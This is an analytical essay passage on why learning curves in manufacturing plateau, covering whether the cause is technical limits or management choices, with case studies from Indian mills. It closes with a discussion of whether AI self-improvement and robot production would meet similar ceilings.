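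Cars are harder to compare because successive models differ so much. A buyer in 1928 got a better car than the Model T, so a chart of car prices would mix improvements in manufacturing with improvements in the car. Eli and colleagues cite work by Raff and Trajtenberg that adjusted for quality and found a large fall in car prices before the Second World War. According to Hounshell, in *Assets, Organizations, Strategies, and Traditions*, labour productivity in American motor-vehicle factories more than doubled in the first full decade after the war. Factory sales nearly quadrupled between 1946 and 1955, so economies of scale probably account for part of the gain.

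Replacement also biases any collection of long cost records. In a hypothetical group of 80 products, half of those still improving stop in each decade and soon disappear from the market. After 30 years only 10 remain, and all 10 have improved throughout. A researcher who collects only cost histories at least 30 years long will find no plateaus, although 70 of the 80 products reached one. The bias depends on whether a better substitute is available. Copper and coal stayed in use without getting much cheaper over the long run, so their level costs remain in the data.

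Buyers may not adopt a better technology even when one exists. Way and colleagues analyse the choice between a mature technology that is cheap but improves slowly and a new one that is expensive but improves quickly. Suppose the mature product costs $50 and no longer improves, while the new one costs $100 after its first 1,000 units and follows an 80% curve. The new product reaches $50 at about unit 8,600. By then its buyers have paid about $107,000 more than the mature product would have cost them. Later savings make up that difference only at about unit 22,000, so switching does not pay if the market will buy fewer units than that.

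An industry in this position could stay on the mature product's plateau indefinitely, even though a better product is technically possible. Way and colleagues find a similar threshold in their model. Investment in the faster-learning technology stays limited below a critical level of demand, and the technology can become dominant above it. Uncertainty about how quickly the new technology will improve, and a preference for early returns, can also favour the older one. A government or a large customer can end the plateau by covering the early losses, even without a new invention.

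### American manufacturing since 2011

*Why has U.S. manufacturing productivity stagnated for over a decade?*, an essay on Noah Smith's economics site Noahpinion, dates the halt to 2011. Output per hour has declined since then, and the stagnation extends across most industries. A sector's output per hour depends on which products and plants make it up as well as on how well each plant works, so the stagnation does not necessarily mean that many learning curves have reached their limits together.

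Before the halt, computer and electronics makers accounted for much of manufacturing's growth. Their real output grew by 22% a year between 1997 and 2007, mainly because statisticians counted faster chips as more output. They produced 10–13% of manufacturing value added, so they contributed roughly 2 to 3 percentage points to the sector's yearly growth. If their growth had slowed to 2% a year, the sector's growth would have fallen by 2 to 2.6 points, even if every other industry had kept growing at the same rate.

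Plant closures can also raise average productivity artificially. Suppose a sector has two factories with equal workforces, one making 100 units an hour and the other 50. When the second closes, average productivity rises from 75 to 100, although the surviving factory has not improved. Competition from China closed many weaker American plants in the 2000s. Houseman and colleagues also found that official statistics often missed the price drop when firms switched to cheaper foreign suppliers, and so counted the savings as productivity growth. These gains would have faded once closures and offshoring slowed, so part of the apparent halt may come from earlier growth having been overstated.

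American manufacturing output has also been roughly flat since 2001, so the sector, like any old plant with constant output, would improve slowly even if its learning curve had not flattened. If it had 50 years' worth of output behind it in 2011, an 80% curve would have cut hours per unit by only about 0.6% a year since then. A shift from long production runs to repairs and custom work would slow progress further, since every order would start near the beginning of a new curve. One manufacturer who commented on the essay thought this had happened in Dayton, Ohio, where large customers such as General Electric had left and the remaining machine shops did mostly small jobs.

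Smith also considers whether manufacturers have used up the main gains from electricity, computers and factory layout. That would be a true technical limit, but several other countries, including Germany, France and South Korea, raised their manufacturing productivity over the same years. Those countries may only have been catching up with American methods, as Smith suggests, and the national figures come from sources that use different definitions. Other explanations, such as low investment in machinery, imply that American factories could improve if their owners spent more. National averages cannot show which explanation is right, because exhausted methods, a changed mix of products and low investment could each produce the same flat productivity.

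## Technical limit or management choice

National figures combine thousands of plants whose productivity may have stalled for different reasons. In a single plant, someone can change the targets, the budget or the methods and see whether hours per unit start falling again.

A plateau in one plant can mean that the process is exhausted, so that nobody could make the product in fewer hours with the present design and equipment. It can also mean that people have stopped looking for savings, because managers believe that none remain or because workers gain nothing by going faster. Or people may know how to save more hours but expect the effort to cost more than it would save. The chart looks the same in all these cases, but hours should respond differently when something changes:

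| What changes | If the process is exhausted | If people have stopped looking | If further savings cost too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers or customers insist on lower cost | Hours stay level | Hours fall | Hours stay level |
| Expected future output rises tenfold | Hours stay level | Hours stay level | Hours fall |
| Someone else pays for engineers | Hours stay level | Hours fall | Hours fall |
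| The plant installs a better process | Hours fall | Hours fall | Hours fall |

Adopting a better process is the least useful test of what caused a plateau, because labor hours should fall whatever the cause. If hours fall when someone else pays for engineers to work on the existing process, that process could still be improved. Telling whether people had stopped looking for savings or had found them too expensive also requires comparing the savings with what the engineers would have cost the plant.

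### When a saving does not repay its cost

Suppose a product takes 10 hours of labour at $40 an hour, or $400 per unit, and engineers can cut the hours by 5% for $100,000. That saves $20 per unit, so the project pays for itself after 5,000 units. A plant that makes 2,000 units a year and will drop the product in two years would lose $20,000 on it. A plant that makes 20,000 a year would recover the money in three months.

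The next 5% cut saves slightly less, because fewer hours remain, and it is probably harder to find. In the version of McNerney's search model that comes closest to an 80% curve, each 5% reduction in cost takes about 17% more trials than the one before. If engineering costs rise at the same rate, the second project costs about $117,000, saves $19 per unit and needs about 6,100 units to pay for itself, while the tenth needs about 32,000 units.

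The table shows how many of these projects are worth doing, assuming the engineers finish them all before the remaining units go into production. It does not include interest.

| Units still to be made | Projects worth doing | Labour cost per unit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | $400 |
| 20,000 | 7 | $279 |
| 200,000 | 18 | $159 |

The plant with 20,000 units to make stops at $279 a unit. Its engineers could take off another 5%, but the plant would need to make just over 21,000 units to recover the cost of doing so. If a customer then ordered another 180,000 units, eleven more projects would become worthwhile and hours would start falling again, even though nobody had learned anything new about the process.

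In this example, each doubling of expected output lowers the final labour cost by about 16%. An analyst comparing plants of different sizes could mistake this for an 84% learning curve, even if nobody had learned anything from repetition. Lapré describes a study by Sinclair and colleagues (2000) that reached a similar conclusion about real cost reductions. They argued that cumulative output mattered because it helped predict future output. Firms chose research and development projects based on expected returns, which depended on expected future output, and those projects produced the cost reductions. If that is right, a product whose sales are about to end should stop improving even if engineers could still improve it.

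A manager has to guess the cost and size of a saving that nobody has found yet. A manager who underestimates the saving will stop searching, just like one who believes the process has no savings left.

### Hirschmann's "ceiling psychology"

Hirschmann thought managers usually underestimated how far an operation could improve. In *Profit from the Learning Curve* he called the belief that an operation has reached its best "ceiling psychology", and argued that this belief helps cause the plateau. He reports that in a number of studies, progress stopped when the time per unit reached the original estimate for the job, but he does not name the studies.

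Hours may stop falling at the estimate because foremen relax once they have met it, or because a good estimator correctly predicted where hours would settle. Managers could test which explanation is right by giving similar departments different targets. Hirschmann mentions that some companies progressed faster when they did not tell the workforce the target rate, which favours his view, though he gives no figures.

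His main example is a subcontractor that worked for an aircraft company on a cost-plus contract, under which the customer pays the supplier's costs plus a profit. The subcontractor expected costs to fall while its staff learned the work and then level off, and they did. The customer kept asking for further reductions, but even the subcontractor's senior managers did not understand why more were needed. The customer then sent a team to explain the learning curve and demonstrate how to keep cutting costs. After that, costs fell along the curve the customer had originally expected.

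The case shows that the process could still be improved, but the subcontractor's beliefs are not the only possible explanation for the plateau. If the contract set profit as a percentage of cost, the subcontractor would have earned less by improving. With an 8% fee, cutting a unit's cost from $100,000 to $80,000 reduces the profit from $8,000 to $6,400. The visiting team also brought methods, not just confidence, so its success does not show that more confidence alone would have been enough.

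In another of his examples, a new machine initially ran at less than half its rated capacity and reached the full rate after about four weeks. The company was about to move its engineers elsewhere when a consultant noticed that output had been following a learning curve. The company kept them on the machine, and within four months output was three times the rated capacity. If the machine ran for the same number of hours each week, this implies a curve of about 75%, far steeper than the 90% Hirschmann gives for machine-paced work. Practice alone is unlikely to have produced it. Probably the engineers changed the machine or the way it was fed, or its makers had rated it very cautiously.

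The decline in refinery maintenance hours paused in 1956. Hirschmann does not report that anyone changed their expectations or methods before the 1958 figure, so the pause may have been ordinary variation in a total that combines many separate jobs. But a manager who took it for a plateau would have had a reason to stop looking for savings.

He also describes a factory that forged wrenches. Its managers knew from experience how many wrenches a die could make before it wore too large, and the number was stable enough to plan around. One evening the sizes began to vary, and an investigator found that a new worker had been breaking the rules by adjusting the furnace temperature. He also noticed that some of the results were good. The steel tolerated much higher temperatures than the specification allowed, and hotter wrenches shrink more as they cool. The factory then started with smaller dies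 and raised the temperature as they wore, which tripled the output of each die.

Hirschmann chose these examples to persuade managers, so they cannot show how often a plateau ends when managers push harder. He acknowledges that companies with long experience of learning curves sometimes fail to get the improvement they predicted, and says that wishing is not enough. But he also writes that further improvement is always possible as long as people seek it. A plant that resumes progress supports this claim, but no plateau could count against it, because he can say that the managers did not try hard enough or gave their foremen poor tools and support.

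### Workers who hold output down

Workers can also cause a plateau deliberately. Hirschmann mentions that assembly workers come to frown on faster work as "rate-breaking" but gives no example.

Piecework can flatten a learning curve before workers reach a technical limit. Suppose a worker earns 10 cents a piece, makes 100 pieces a day and discovers a way to make 150. The worker's daily pay rises from $10 to $15 until managers notice and cut the rate to less than 7 cents. Everyone on the job must then make 150 pieces to earn the original $10. Workers who expect this will hide the better method and discourage colleagues from using it, so the plant's recorded time per piece will level off well above the time needed.

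Workers who already know a faster method can use it as soon as managers guarantee the rate or share the savings, so their output should jump within days, whereas workers who are still developing a method should improve gradually. At the steel melt shop, Hendel and Spiegel saw gradual growth and no jump in output to match the bonus scheme, which suggests that workers there were not holding back much speed.

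Lapré cites a study by Arthur and Huntley (2005) of an auto-parts plant with a gainsharing programme, in which employees receive part of the money they save the company. Costs fell as managers put more of the employees' ideas into practice. The result is equally consistent with the programme giving workers a reason to mention savings they already knew about and with it prompting them to think of new ones.

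### Free consultants in Indian weaving mills

Better evidence comes from a randomized experiment in cotton-weaving mills near Mumbai, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011). The researchers hired an international consulting firm to work with 17 family-owned firms, which had typically been in business for 20 years and had about 270 employees each. They assigned 14 plants to receive five months of free consulting and 6 control plants to receive only the first month's diagnosis.

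The consultants tried to introduce 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as maintaining machines regularly, keeping the floor clear and labelling stocks of yarn. Before the experiment, 93% of the treatment plants recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29% looked at the records every day or by type of defect, and none had a routine for acting on them. A faulty loom could spoil cloth for weeks, but after managers began meeting daily to discuss defects, they could deal with it the next day.

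The treatment plants' use of the practices rose from about 26% to 63%, while the control plants' use rose by about 12 percentage points. Defects fell by about a third and stocks of yarn by about 16%, relative to the control plants. Bloom and colleagues' 2011 working paper put the productivity gain at 11%, and the version published in 2013 put it at 17% in the first year. The programme did not lead the firms to buy equipment or hire workers, so the gain came from running the same looms differently.

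Repetition would have taken a long time to produce a gain of that size. On an 80% curve, a mill with 20 years of steady output would reduce its unit cost by less than 2% in another year, and would need another twelve or thirteen years to become 17% more productive.

The experiment also allows a rough test of whether the improvements had been too expensive. Economists have often assumed that firms with few quality controls have good reasons for it. Where wages are very low, for example, repairing defects may be cheaper than preventing them. Bloom and colleagues estimated that a firm would have had to pay about $250,000 for the consulting and that annual profits rose by about $230,000, so it would have recovered the cost in about 13 months. They calculated the profit from changes in defects, stocks and output because the owners would not share their accounts.

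They concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of information. Many owners had never heard of some of the practices, and many thought they did not need quality control because their cloth was as good as that of other local firms. When the consultants telephoned 66 firms to offer the free programme, only 17 agreed to take part. Those that refused mostly said they did not need help with management or that the programme would take too much of their senior managers' time, about one day a week. The first reason is very close to Hirschmann's ceiling psychology. The managers' time is a cost that the $250,000 does not include.

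The experiment covered only 20 plants, whose owners had volunteered. The consulting firm collected the data on its own success, although a researcher visited every other month or so to check its reports. The effect of being watched is less of a concern, because consultants also visited the control plants regularly and nobody told those plants that they were controls. A more important weakness here is that the researchers chose the mills because they were large and typical of the industry, not because their productivity had levelled off. Changes in the control plants' quality, stocks and output scattered around zero, which is consistent with a plateau, but the record is short.

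Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned nine years later and reported in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) that the original treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though they still used many more than the control plants did. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. Firms most often said they had dropped a practice because managers had left or directors lacked time. If directors' time limits a mill, some of the improvements may cost more than the payback calculation suggests, and a plant must keep spending that time to hold on to its gains.

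### Training at a rail mill

The weaving firms faced little pressure, since firms had difficulty entering the market and growing, and badly managed ones could survive. A competitor can have the same effect as Hirschmann's insistent customer. Das, Krishna and colleagues (2013), in *Back on the Rails*, studied India's largest rail mill, a state-owned plant, when it faced the threat of a new rival. Output per active shift rose by 28% in three years, with hardly any change in equipment or employment. Hendel and Spiegel add that defects halved and delays from employees' mistakes fell by 43%.

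On an 80% curve, cumulative output would have to more than double for repetition to produce a 28% gain, and only a fairly new mill could do that in three years. Das and colleagues attributed over half the gain to training aimed specifically at improving rail output. They knew when each training programme took place and who worked on each shift, so they could compare shifts with different numbers of trained workers. This is more convincing than comparing the mill before and after training, because a better furnace or a larger order would have helped trained and untrained crews alike.

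The evidence that the rival caused the improvement is weaker, because the study follows a single mill and has no comparable mill without a new competitor. Still, a training course evidently corrected mistakes that experienced workers had kept making through years of rolling rails. Unlike the weaving mills, the rail mill improved largely through its workers' skills, without new management routines.

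### Why deliberate effort can fail

In both Indian studies, the gains came from deliberate effort, which Levy called induced learning. Levy's 1965 study found that earlier experience and training explained why some workers learned faster than others. Lapré notes that neither varied over time in Levy's data, so the study could not measure what happens when a plant adds training.

Adler and Clark (1991) tracked cumulative engineering and training in two production departments. Productivity rose with engineering and fell with training in one department, and the pattern was reversed in the other. Adler and Clark suggested that the purpose of the engineering might matter, since changes that make a product easier to build raise productivity, while changes that improve its performance can disrupt production.

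*Profit from the Learning Curve* describes an aircraft plant where too much engineering seems to have caused the plateau. The costs of one model were not falling, and the staff blamed the changes that the government kept ordering. The general manager found that the plant's engineers were adding their own changes each time, reasoning that production had to stop anyway. He moved 15% of the design and tool engineers to another contract. After 30 days, the extra changes had dropped to four for every government change, and costs began to fall. After he moved engineers twice more, the extra changes dropped to about two and a half, and costs returned to the expected curve. Adding engineers to look for improvements would probably have made the plateau last longer.

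Lapré, Mukherjee and Van Wassenhove (2000) offer a more general explanation of why some projects help and others hurt. They worked with a tyre cord plant where an earlier study had examined 62 quality-improvement projects from a single decade. As Lapré summarises it, they rated each project on two scales: how far it had produced an understanding of why a problem occurred, through science and statistical experiments, and how far it had produced know-how, by adjusting the process and following up the results. They then compared the number of completed projects of each type with the plant's waste rate, the share of cord it had to scrap.

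Only two of the four types of project had a measurable effect on waste. Waste fell faster as the plant completed more projects that scored high on both understanding and know-how, and more slowly as it completed more projects that explained a problem without finding settings that worked on the factory floor. Experts from the company's central research department had often proposed these untested theories.

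A manager who had paid for a series of such theories and seen waste level off could easily conclude that the process could not be improved further. A failed project is therefore poor evidence of a technical limit unless projects of its kind usually work. Knowing which kind works did not guarantee success either. The tyre-cord company ran one production line as a laboratory, and the line's projects consistently succeeded, but the results were disappointing when other plants copied it. Lapré and Van Wassenhove found that the other plants had neglected to win managers' support and to bring together people with different kinds of knowledge.

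Improvement can also stop without anyone deciding to stop it. Lapré describes research by Tucker and colleagues, who observed hospital nurses dealing with 120 problems in their daily work. In 92% of cases the nurses worked around the problem and ignored its possible causes, so it could come back. They were busy, took pride in coping alone, and hesitated to take up doctors' time. An assembly worker who files a badly fitting part to size on every unit is also working around a problem. The worker may file faster each week and then level off, but correcting the machine that makes the part would save more.

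### Why plants learn at different rates

Supporters of the management explanation also point out that learning rates differ greatly. Dutton and Thomas (1984) collected studies with progress ratios from 55% to 108%. After four doublings of cumulative output, cost falls to 9% of its starting level at the first ratio and rises to 136% at the second. Lapré argues that managers should therefore treat the learning rate as something they control.

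The range is too wide to support that argument by itself, because it comes from studies of different products, periods and measures of cost. Some of the spread must come from the technology, since assembly improves faster than machining. In *The History of Progress Functions as a Managerial Technology*, Dutton, Thomas and Butler found that researchers in different disciplines had studied progress functions separately, and that applied researchers often ignored the conditions that the leading theorists thought important. A planner who uses an average ratio from such a collection is relying on conditions at other plants without knowing what they were.

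Comparisons of organisations that do the same work are more useful. Lapré cites a study of 16 hospitals that adopted the same new technique for heart surgery and learned it at very different rates. The researchers looked closely at two of them, which differed in how stable their surgical teams were, whether the teams discussed each operation afterwards and how the surgeons coached them. Two hospitals are too few to show which difference mattered.

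Wiersma (2007) studied more cases, 27 regions of the Dutch postal company. Regions learned faster if they had more spare capacity, more temporary staff, a more varied mix of products and fewer conflicting goals. The effect of spare capacity fits what Tucker saw in the hospitals, because people with no free time can only patch problems. The effect of temporary staff is surprising, since plants usually lose experience when workers leave.

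Differences in productivity levels are more relevant to plateaus than differences in learning rates, because a slow learner may still be improving. Bloom and colleagues cite research on American plants that make simple, uniform products such as cement, block ice and white bread. In those industries, the plant at the 90th percentile is about twice as productive as the one at the 10th. If both have stopped improving, the less productive plant has probably not reached the technical limit. But it may have older equipment, and its owners may have worked out that replacing it would be unprofitable.

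### The case for a limit to repetition

Anyone who believes in technical limits can accept all of these results and reasonably reply that each successful intervention changed how people worked. The weavers' managers began holding daily meetings and maintaining their looms, the rail workers took courses, and the subcontractor learned its customer's methods. The results don't show that people would have become any faster by continuing to work in the old way. By McCarthy's strict definition, each plant replaced a process that had reached its plateau with a new one.

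The Indian mills are good evidence that there is a limit to what firms learn by repetition. After about 20 years of weaving cloth, most had not worked out for themselves that they should sort their yarn by colour or check their defect records every day. Their experience fits Young's theory of bounded learning well.

Hirschmann cites Cornell researchers who studied IBM and found two items that seemed to have reached a plateau but showed continued learning after they moved to another firm. This seems to show that the plateaus were not technical limits, but he does not give the hours per unit at each firm, which are needed to check. Suppose the first firm had levelled off at 10 hours per unit, and the second began at 30 and worked down to 12. The second firm would have learned a good deal but would still be slower than the first. The transfer would show that the first firm had stopped improving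 too early only if the second got below 10 hours, and even then the second firm might have used different tools.

The interventions also mostly helped plants catch up with others. All 38 practices were already standard in richer countries, and the treatment plants still used only 63% of them at the end. The experiment therefore shows how far the mills were from the best existing methods, but it did not test whether those methods could improve further. To test for a technical limit, researchers would have to intervene repeatedly, with methods that had worked elsewhere, in a plant that already matched the best in its industry. If the gains shrank with each round and finally stopped, that would be strong evidence that the process was exhausted. None of the studies above ran such a test.

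The reply cannot be tested if every better method counts as a new process, because every plateau then marks the limit of its process by definition. A claim about technical limits is testable only if it specifies what stays fixed. The claim that these looms could not weave more cloth holds the looms fixed, and the experiment refuted it. But the looms may well have been unable to weave more cloth unless managers ran the mill differently.

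An estimator who forecast no improvement for the control plants would have been roughly right, because nobody was going to make them change. But an owner who took that forecast as the technical limit of the looms would have missed a 17% gain in a single year.

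## From plateaus to a ceiling on self-improvement

The Indian weaving mills ran for about 20 years without adopting practices that consultants introduced within months. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether a machine that worked on improving itself would get stuck in a similar way. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who expected the opposite. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

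Industrial plateaus suggest an argument against that expectation, in four steps:

1. Repeating a fixed task with fixed tools yields a bounded gain.
2. The people and plants that kept improving for many years changed their tools, designs or methods.
3. An agent that only repeats its own work will therefore meet a ceiling.
4. Firms can also redesign their work, and they still improved at a steady or falling rate, so the ability to redesign does not by itself make improvement speed up.

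### Where the argument could fail

Records of individual workers support fairly well the claim that gains from pure repetition are bounded. The spinners Leunig studied stopped improving after two years, and Arrow and Young both expected repetition to bring diminishing gains. The claim is weaker for varied work. In Novikov's model, a worker who keeps meeting unfamiliar situations keeps learning, and an AI system that writes software may rarely see the same problem twice.

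The plants that improved for ten years or more all changed something, but almost any plant changes something in ten years. To show that the changes caused the improvement, a researcher would have to find that stagnant plants had changed less. The experiment in the Indian mills comes closest to such a comparison.

If repetition can improve performance only up to a limit, an agent that only repeats its work must reach a ceiling, but few of the systems in this debate would only repeat their work. Chess programs show how much redesign can add. According to Yudkowsky, each equal gain in a fixed program's rating takes a multiple of the computing power that the last gain took. IBM's Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Rybka 3, was rated 3,202 and ran at 2.4 billion. On the usual rating scale, a player rated 500 points below an opponent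 is expected to score only about 5% in a match, so Rybka's better algorithms more than made up for having a fifth of the computing power. But people wrote those algorithms, so the case does not show that a program can redesign itself.

The claim about firms matters most, since firms have engineers and can change nearly everything about a process. Their record is discouraging for anyone who expects acceleration, since even the steel melt shop, which improved for twelve years, did so more slowly as time went on. But the engineers at a steelworks that learns to cast billets faster remain about as capable as they were, whereas in Good's scenario the improvers themselves get better. Firms also stop searching when their expected orders no longer justify the cost, so the point where they stop is weak evidence of what a longer search would find.

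### Level and speed

A ceiling on how far one design can improve is different from a limit on how fast improvement comes. In De Jong's oven example, repetition could never yield more than a fourfold gain. If every design has the same fourfold limit and each new design starts where the last one stopped, three successive designs allow a gain of up to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64-fold, and five allow up to 1,024-fold.

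New designs often start out worse than the mature ones they replace, as new products do in Young's model. If each new design starts at twice its predecessor's final cost, the second and third designs add only a twofold gain each, and the total is 16-fold. If physics allows no fourth design, that total is a ceiling on the level. Otherwise, what matters is how long each design takes to find and master. The table assumes the full fourfold gain per design and five years for the first.

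| Time for each later design | Years to reach 64-fold | Years to reach 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the one before | 15 | 25 |
| Twice as long as the one before | 35 | 155 |
| Half as long as the one before | 8.75 | 9.7 |

In every row, repetition stops helping after a fourfold gain, so a forecaster cannot use evidence of plateaus within a design to determine which row applies. That depends on r, how many times more research each new design takes than the last, and s, how many times more productive researchers become once they have mastered a design. Each new design takes r/s times as long as the last.

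In a factory, s is close to 1, so the time per design grows whenever new designs get harder to find. If a machine does its own research and applies the whole fourfold gain to that research, s could be as high as 4. Designs would then arrive faster and faster as long as each took less than four times as much research as the last.

A value of 4 is probably too generous, because research involves waiting for experiments as well as thinking. If half of the research time goes on experiments that the machine cannot speed up, a fourfold gain in thinking speed shortens the total from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 0.625, which makes s only 1.6. Waiting now takes up 80% of the time, so a second fourfold gain speeds research up by less than 1.2 times. If each design takes twice as much research as the last, progress slows from the start. The experiments limit research in the same way that De Jong's incompressible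 part limits gains in making the product.

### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, extrapolated an experience curve far beyond any factory record. They considered robots that could do all physical work, including making more robots, under the direction of AI systems as capable as the best human workers. They estimated that with current technology such a robot population might double in about a year, and that the doubling time would shrink as robots became cheaper to build.

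The post estimates that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots have been made so far and that the earth's solar energy could support about 10^14, a billion times as many. From cost records in other industries, it infers that the doubling time falls tenfold for every one to five factors of ten that production grows. The middle value, three, corresponds to a 79% learning curve. At that rate, a billionfold increase in production, or nine factors of ten, would cut the doubling time by three factors of ten, from a year to about nine hours. In the slowest case, five, it would still fall to a few days.

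The calculation includes no plateau, although it covers 30 doublings beyond the first 100,000 units and Ford managed about seven beyond that point with the Model T. If 5% of the initial doubling time could not be reduced, the doubling time would fall to about 19 days instead of nine hours, and with 25% it would stay above three months. Davidson and Hadshar give a similar caveat that other equipment, such as factories or infrastructure, might have a less favourable learning curve and hold everything else back.

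Even with the 5% floor, the number of robots would keep doubling every 19 days until energy ran short. A plateau in unit cost would only stop that growth from accelerating. A plateau would affect a manufacturer differently, because its output depends on what customers order.

One commenter argued that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than about a year, because a solar panel takes between one and four years to collect the energy needed to make another panel. Another commenter replied that this is true only of today's panels, and that duckweed, a small water plant, can double in a day or two. If the reply is right, a panel that takes less energy to make would lower the minimum copying time.

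The calculation also depends on research, not just repetition. One of its sources measures accumulated research spending instead of units produced, so Davidson and Hadshar assume that total robot research doubles whenever the robot population does. Their forecast is therefore sensitive to evidence that research yields less and less per dollar, but hardly to evidence that workers stop improving at a fixed task.

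### The exchange about plateaus

In the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, a commenter doubted that the same experience curve would hold for designers of different ability, and argued that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, should need fewer doublings of production to halve a cost. One author replied that it might learn ten times as much from each robot. Its cost at any given output would then equal the cost people reach after making ten times as many robots. On a 79% curve, that cost is 54% lower than people's at the same output, but it still falls at the same rate per doubling.

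The commenter then asked whether a factory run by ten-year-olds would have to build ten times as many robots to reach the same price, and afterwards follow the same curve as everyone else. The author thought the children might plateau much sooner, or never make a working robot at all. That suggested a different way to think about superintelligence, in which human engineers might reach a plateau while the AI went on to a better one.

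The author still found it implausible that the AI's curve would stay steeper forever. Suppose people follow a 79% curve and the AI a 71% curve from the same starting cost. To match the cost of the AI's hundredth robot, people must make 1,000, or ten times as many. To match the cost of its millionth, they must make a billion, or a thousand times as many. The author saw no reason for the gap to keep widening.

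The commenter answered that a plateau has this effect, because past a certain point more production no longer lowers the cost. A more capable designer can also avoid much of the trial and error. Modern engineers can build a rope bridge that carries the required load on the first attempt, while earlier builders might have failed a thousand times first.

The author ended by guessing that experience curves level off near the limits of current technology, and that research must then open a new curve. If such research counts as part of the curve, the author expected a plateau only near the ultimate limits of technology, or perhaps near the limits of people's ability to design it. In that case the two sides mostly agree that plateaus exist, but differ over whether the technology or its designers cause them.

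Neither side cited plant records, although these bear on both claims. Many plateaus in those records ended when a new machine or method arrived, which fits the author's guess. The claim that a more capable designer would get past a human plateau has less support. The consultants in the Indian mills brought methods that already existed elsewhere, whereas a designer working at the frontier would have to invent new ones.

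### Returns to accumulated effort

Yudkowsky asks how much further improvement a machine gets when it puts its gains back into improving itself. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The key number, k, is how many new neutrons one neutron leads to on average. Each time the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod further out, the neutron level rose and then settled at a new steady state. After the last pull, k was slightly above 1, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

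When k is below 1, each neutron leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons in all. The total is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. Someone who had watched only the earlier pulls would have seen a series of plateaus, each higher than the last, and might have predicted another. Fermi could predict the change because he understood what happened inside the pile. Yudkowsky says he intends no argument by analogy, but the example shows why past plateaus are a poor guide to what comes next when something is moving k towards 1.

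He also describes a case where self-improvement dies out. If better designs are so rare that work w brings a return of only log(w), a machine that reinvests the return gets log(w + log(w)) next time. With w at 1,000, the first and second returns are both about 6.91, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. Factory curves imply larger gains. On a 79% curve, each tenfold increase in accumulated output raises productivity 2.2-fold, whereas with logarithmic returns each tenfold increase in work adds only a fixed amount to the return.

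Yudkowsky himself expects large and sustained returns. As evidence, he notes that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he calls this version of the argument greatly oversimplified. In the terms above, r was not large for those steps. Other examples on his list suggest smaller returns. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet American productivity growth was slower after the 1970s than before. He suspects that social factors dilute the work of added researchers, but also mentions that later science may simply be harder. He concludes that no single growth law covers all these cases.

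Intel's experience is closest to a factory's. The company put exponentially more money and researcher-hours into each generation of processors. New designs became more expensive to find, but each one brought enough improvement that computing power grew faster than the investment.

Yudkowsky's main objection to extending such curves is that people produced them. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes what human engineers achieved while thinking at a constant speed. If the researchers ran on the chips they were designing, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 and the next 4.5, and the whole infinite series would finish within 36 months. He offers this as a reason to expect the old curve to break upwards, not as a forecast. By the same reasoning, a plateau in a plant run by people may reflect their abilities as well as the limits of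 the process.

The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in a long debate on the subject, distrusts reasoning of this kind. He argues that people can invent new abstractions too easily and should first show that they work on familiar cases. Nobody has directly measured Yudkowsky's difficulty curve for chip design, though transistors are easy to count. Someone who shares Hanson's caution will give the industrial record more weight because the improvement in it was measured. But that record covers only improvers whose own abilities stayed roughly constant, so it does not show what happens when those abilities change.

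Yudkowsky accepts that a machine improving its own code would eventually hit a ceiling. He expects it to go far before then by choosing improvements that bring quick gains. He compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. If the machine can keep reinvesting at the hourly rate for a year, its total return is more than 6,000-fold.

That result depends on the gains staying equally easy to find. On a 79% curve, each further gain of 0.1% takes about 0.3% more work than the one before. If the first takes an hour, a year of searching yields only a threefold improvement, or about 4.3-fold if the machine also uses each gain to search faster. The investment that returned 100-fold in a year is then much better. The difference between 4-fold and 6,000-fold comes entirely from an assumption about how quickly improvements become harder to find.

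### Predicting when a trend will level off

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects forecasts that growth was about to level off in an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, and which later figures contradicted. Solar forecasters predicted year after year that installations would level off, but growth continued at the same rate. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted several curves to a chart by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The next model released did not follow the path the team had thought likely.

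One example counts installations and the other measures what AI systems can do, so neither is a learning curve. They show that forecasters can be wrong about when a trend will end even if they are right that it must end.

According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *My model is that most industries start with fast s-curve like growth*, industries typically plateau after fast growth and then often decline. The same discussion describes many published cost histories as S-shaped in appearance, though nobody there fitted curves to check. It also describes overlapping S-curves, which resemble the successive designs in the example above, as hard to measure because advances in one industry feed into others.

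A collection of failed forecasts leaves out the trends that did stop when predicted. Yudkowsky mentions an example from computing. The speed at which processors carry out sequential instructions had risen regularly for decades, but that trend broke down in 2004, while transistor density kept growing. A 2003 prediction that chips were about to plateau would have been right about sequential speed and wrong about transistor density.
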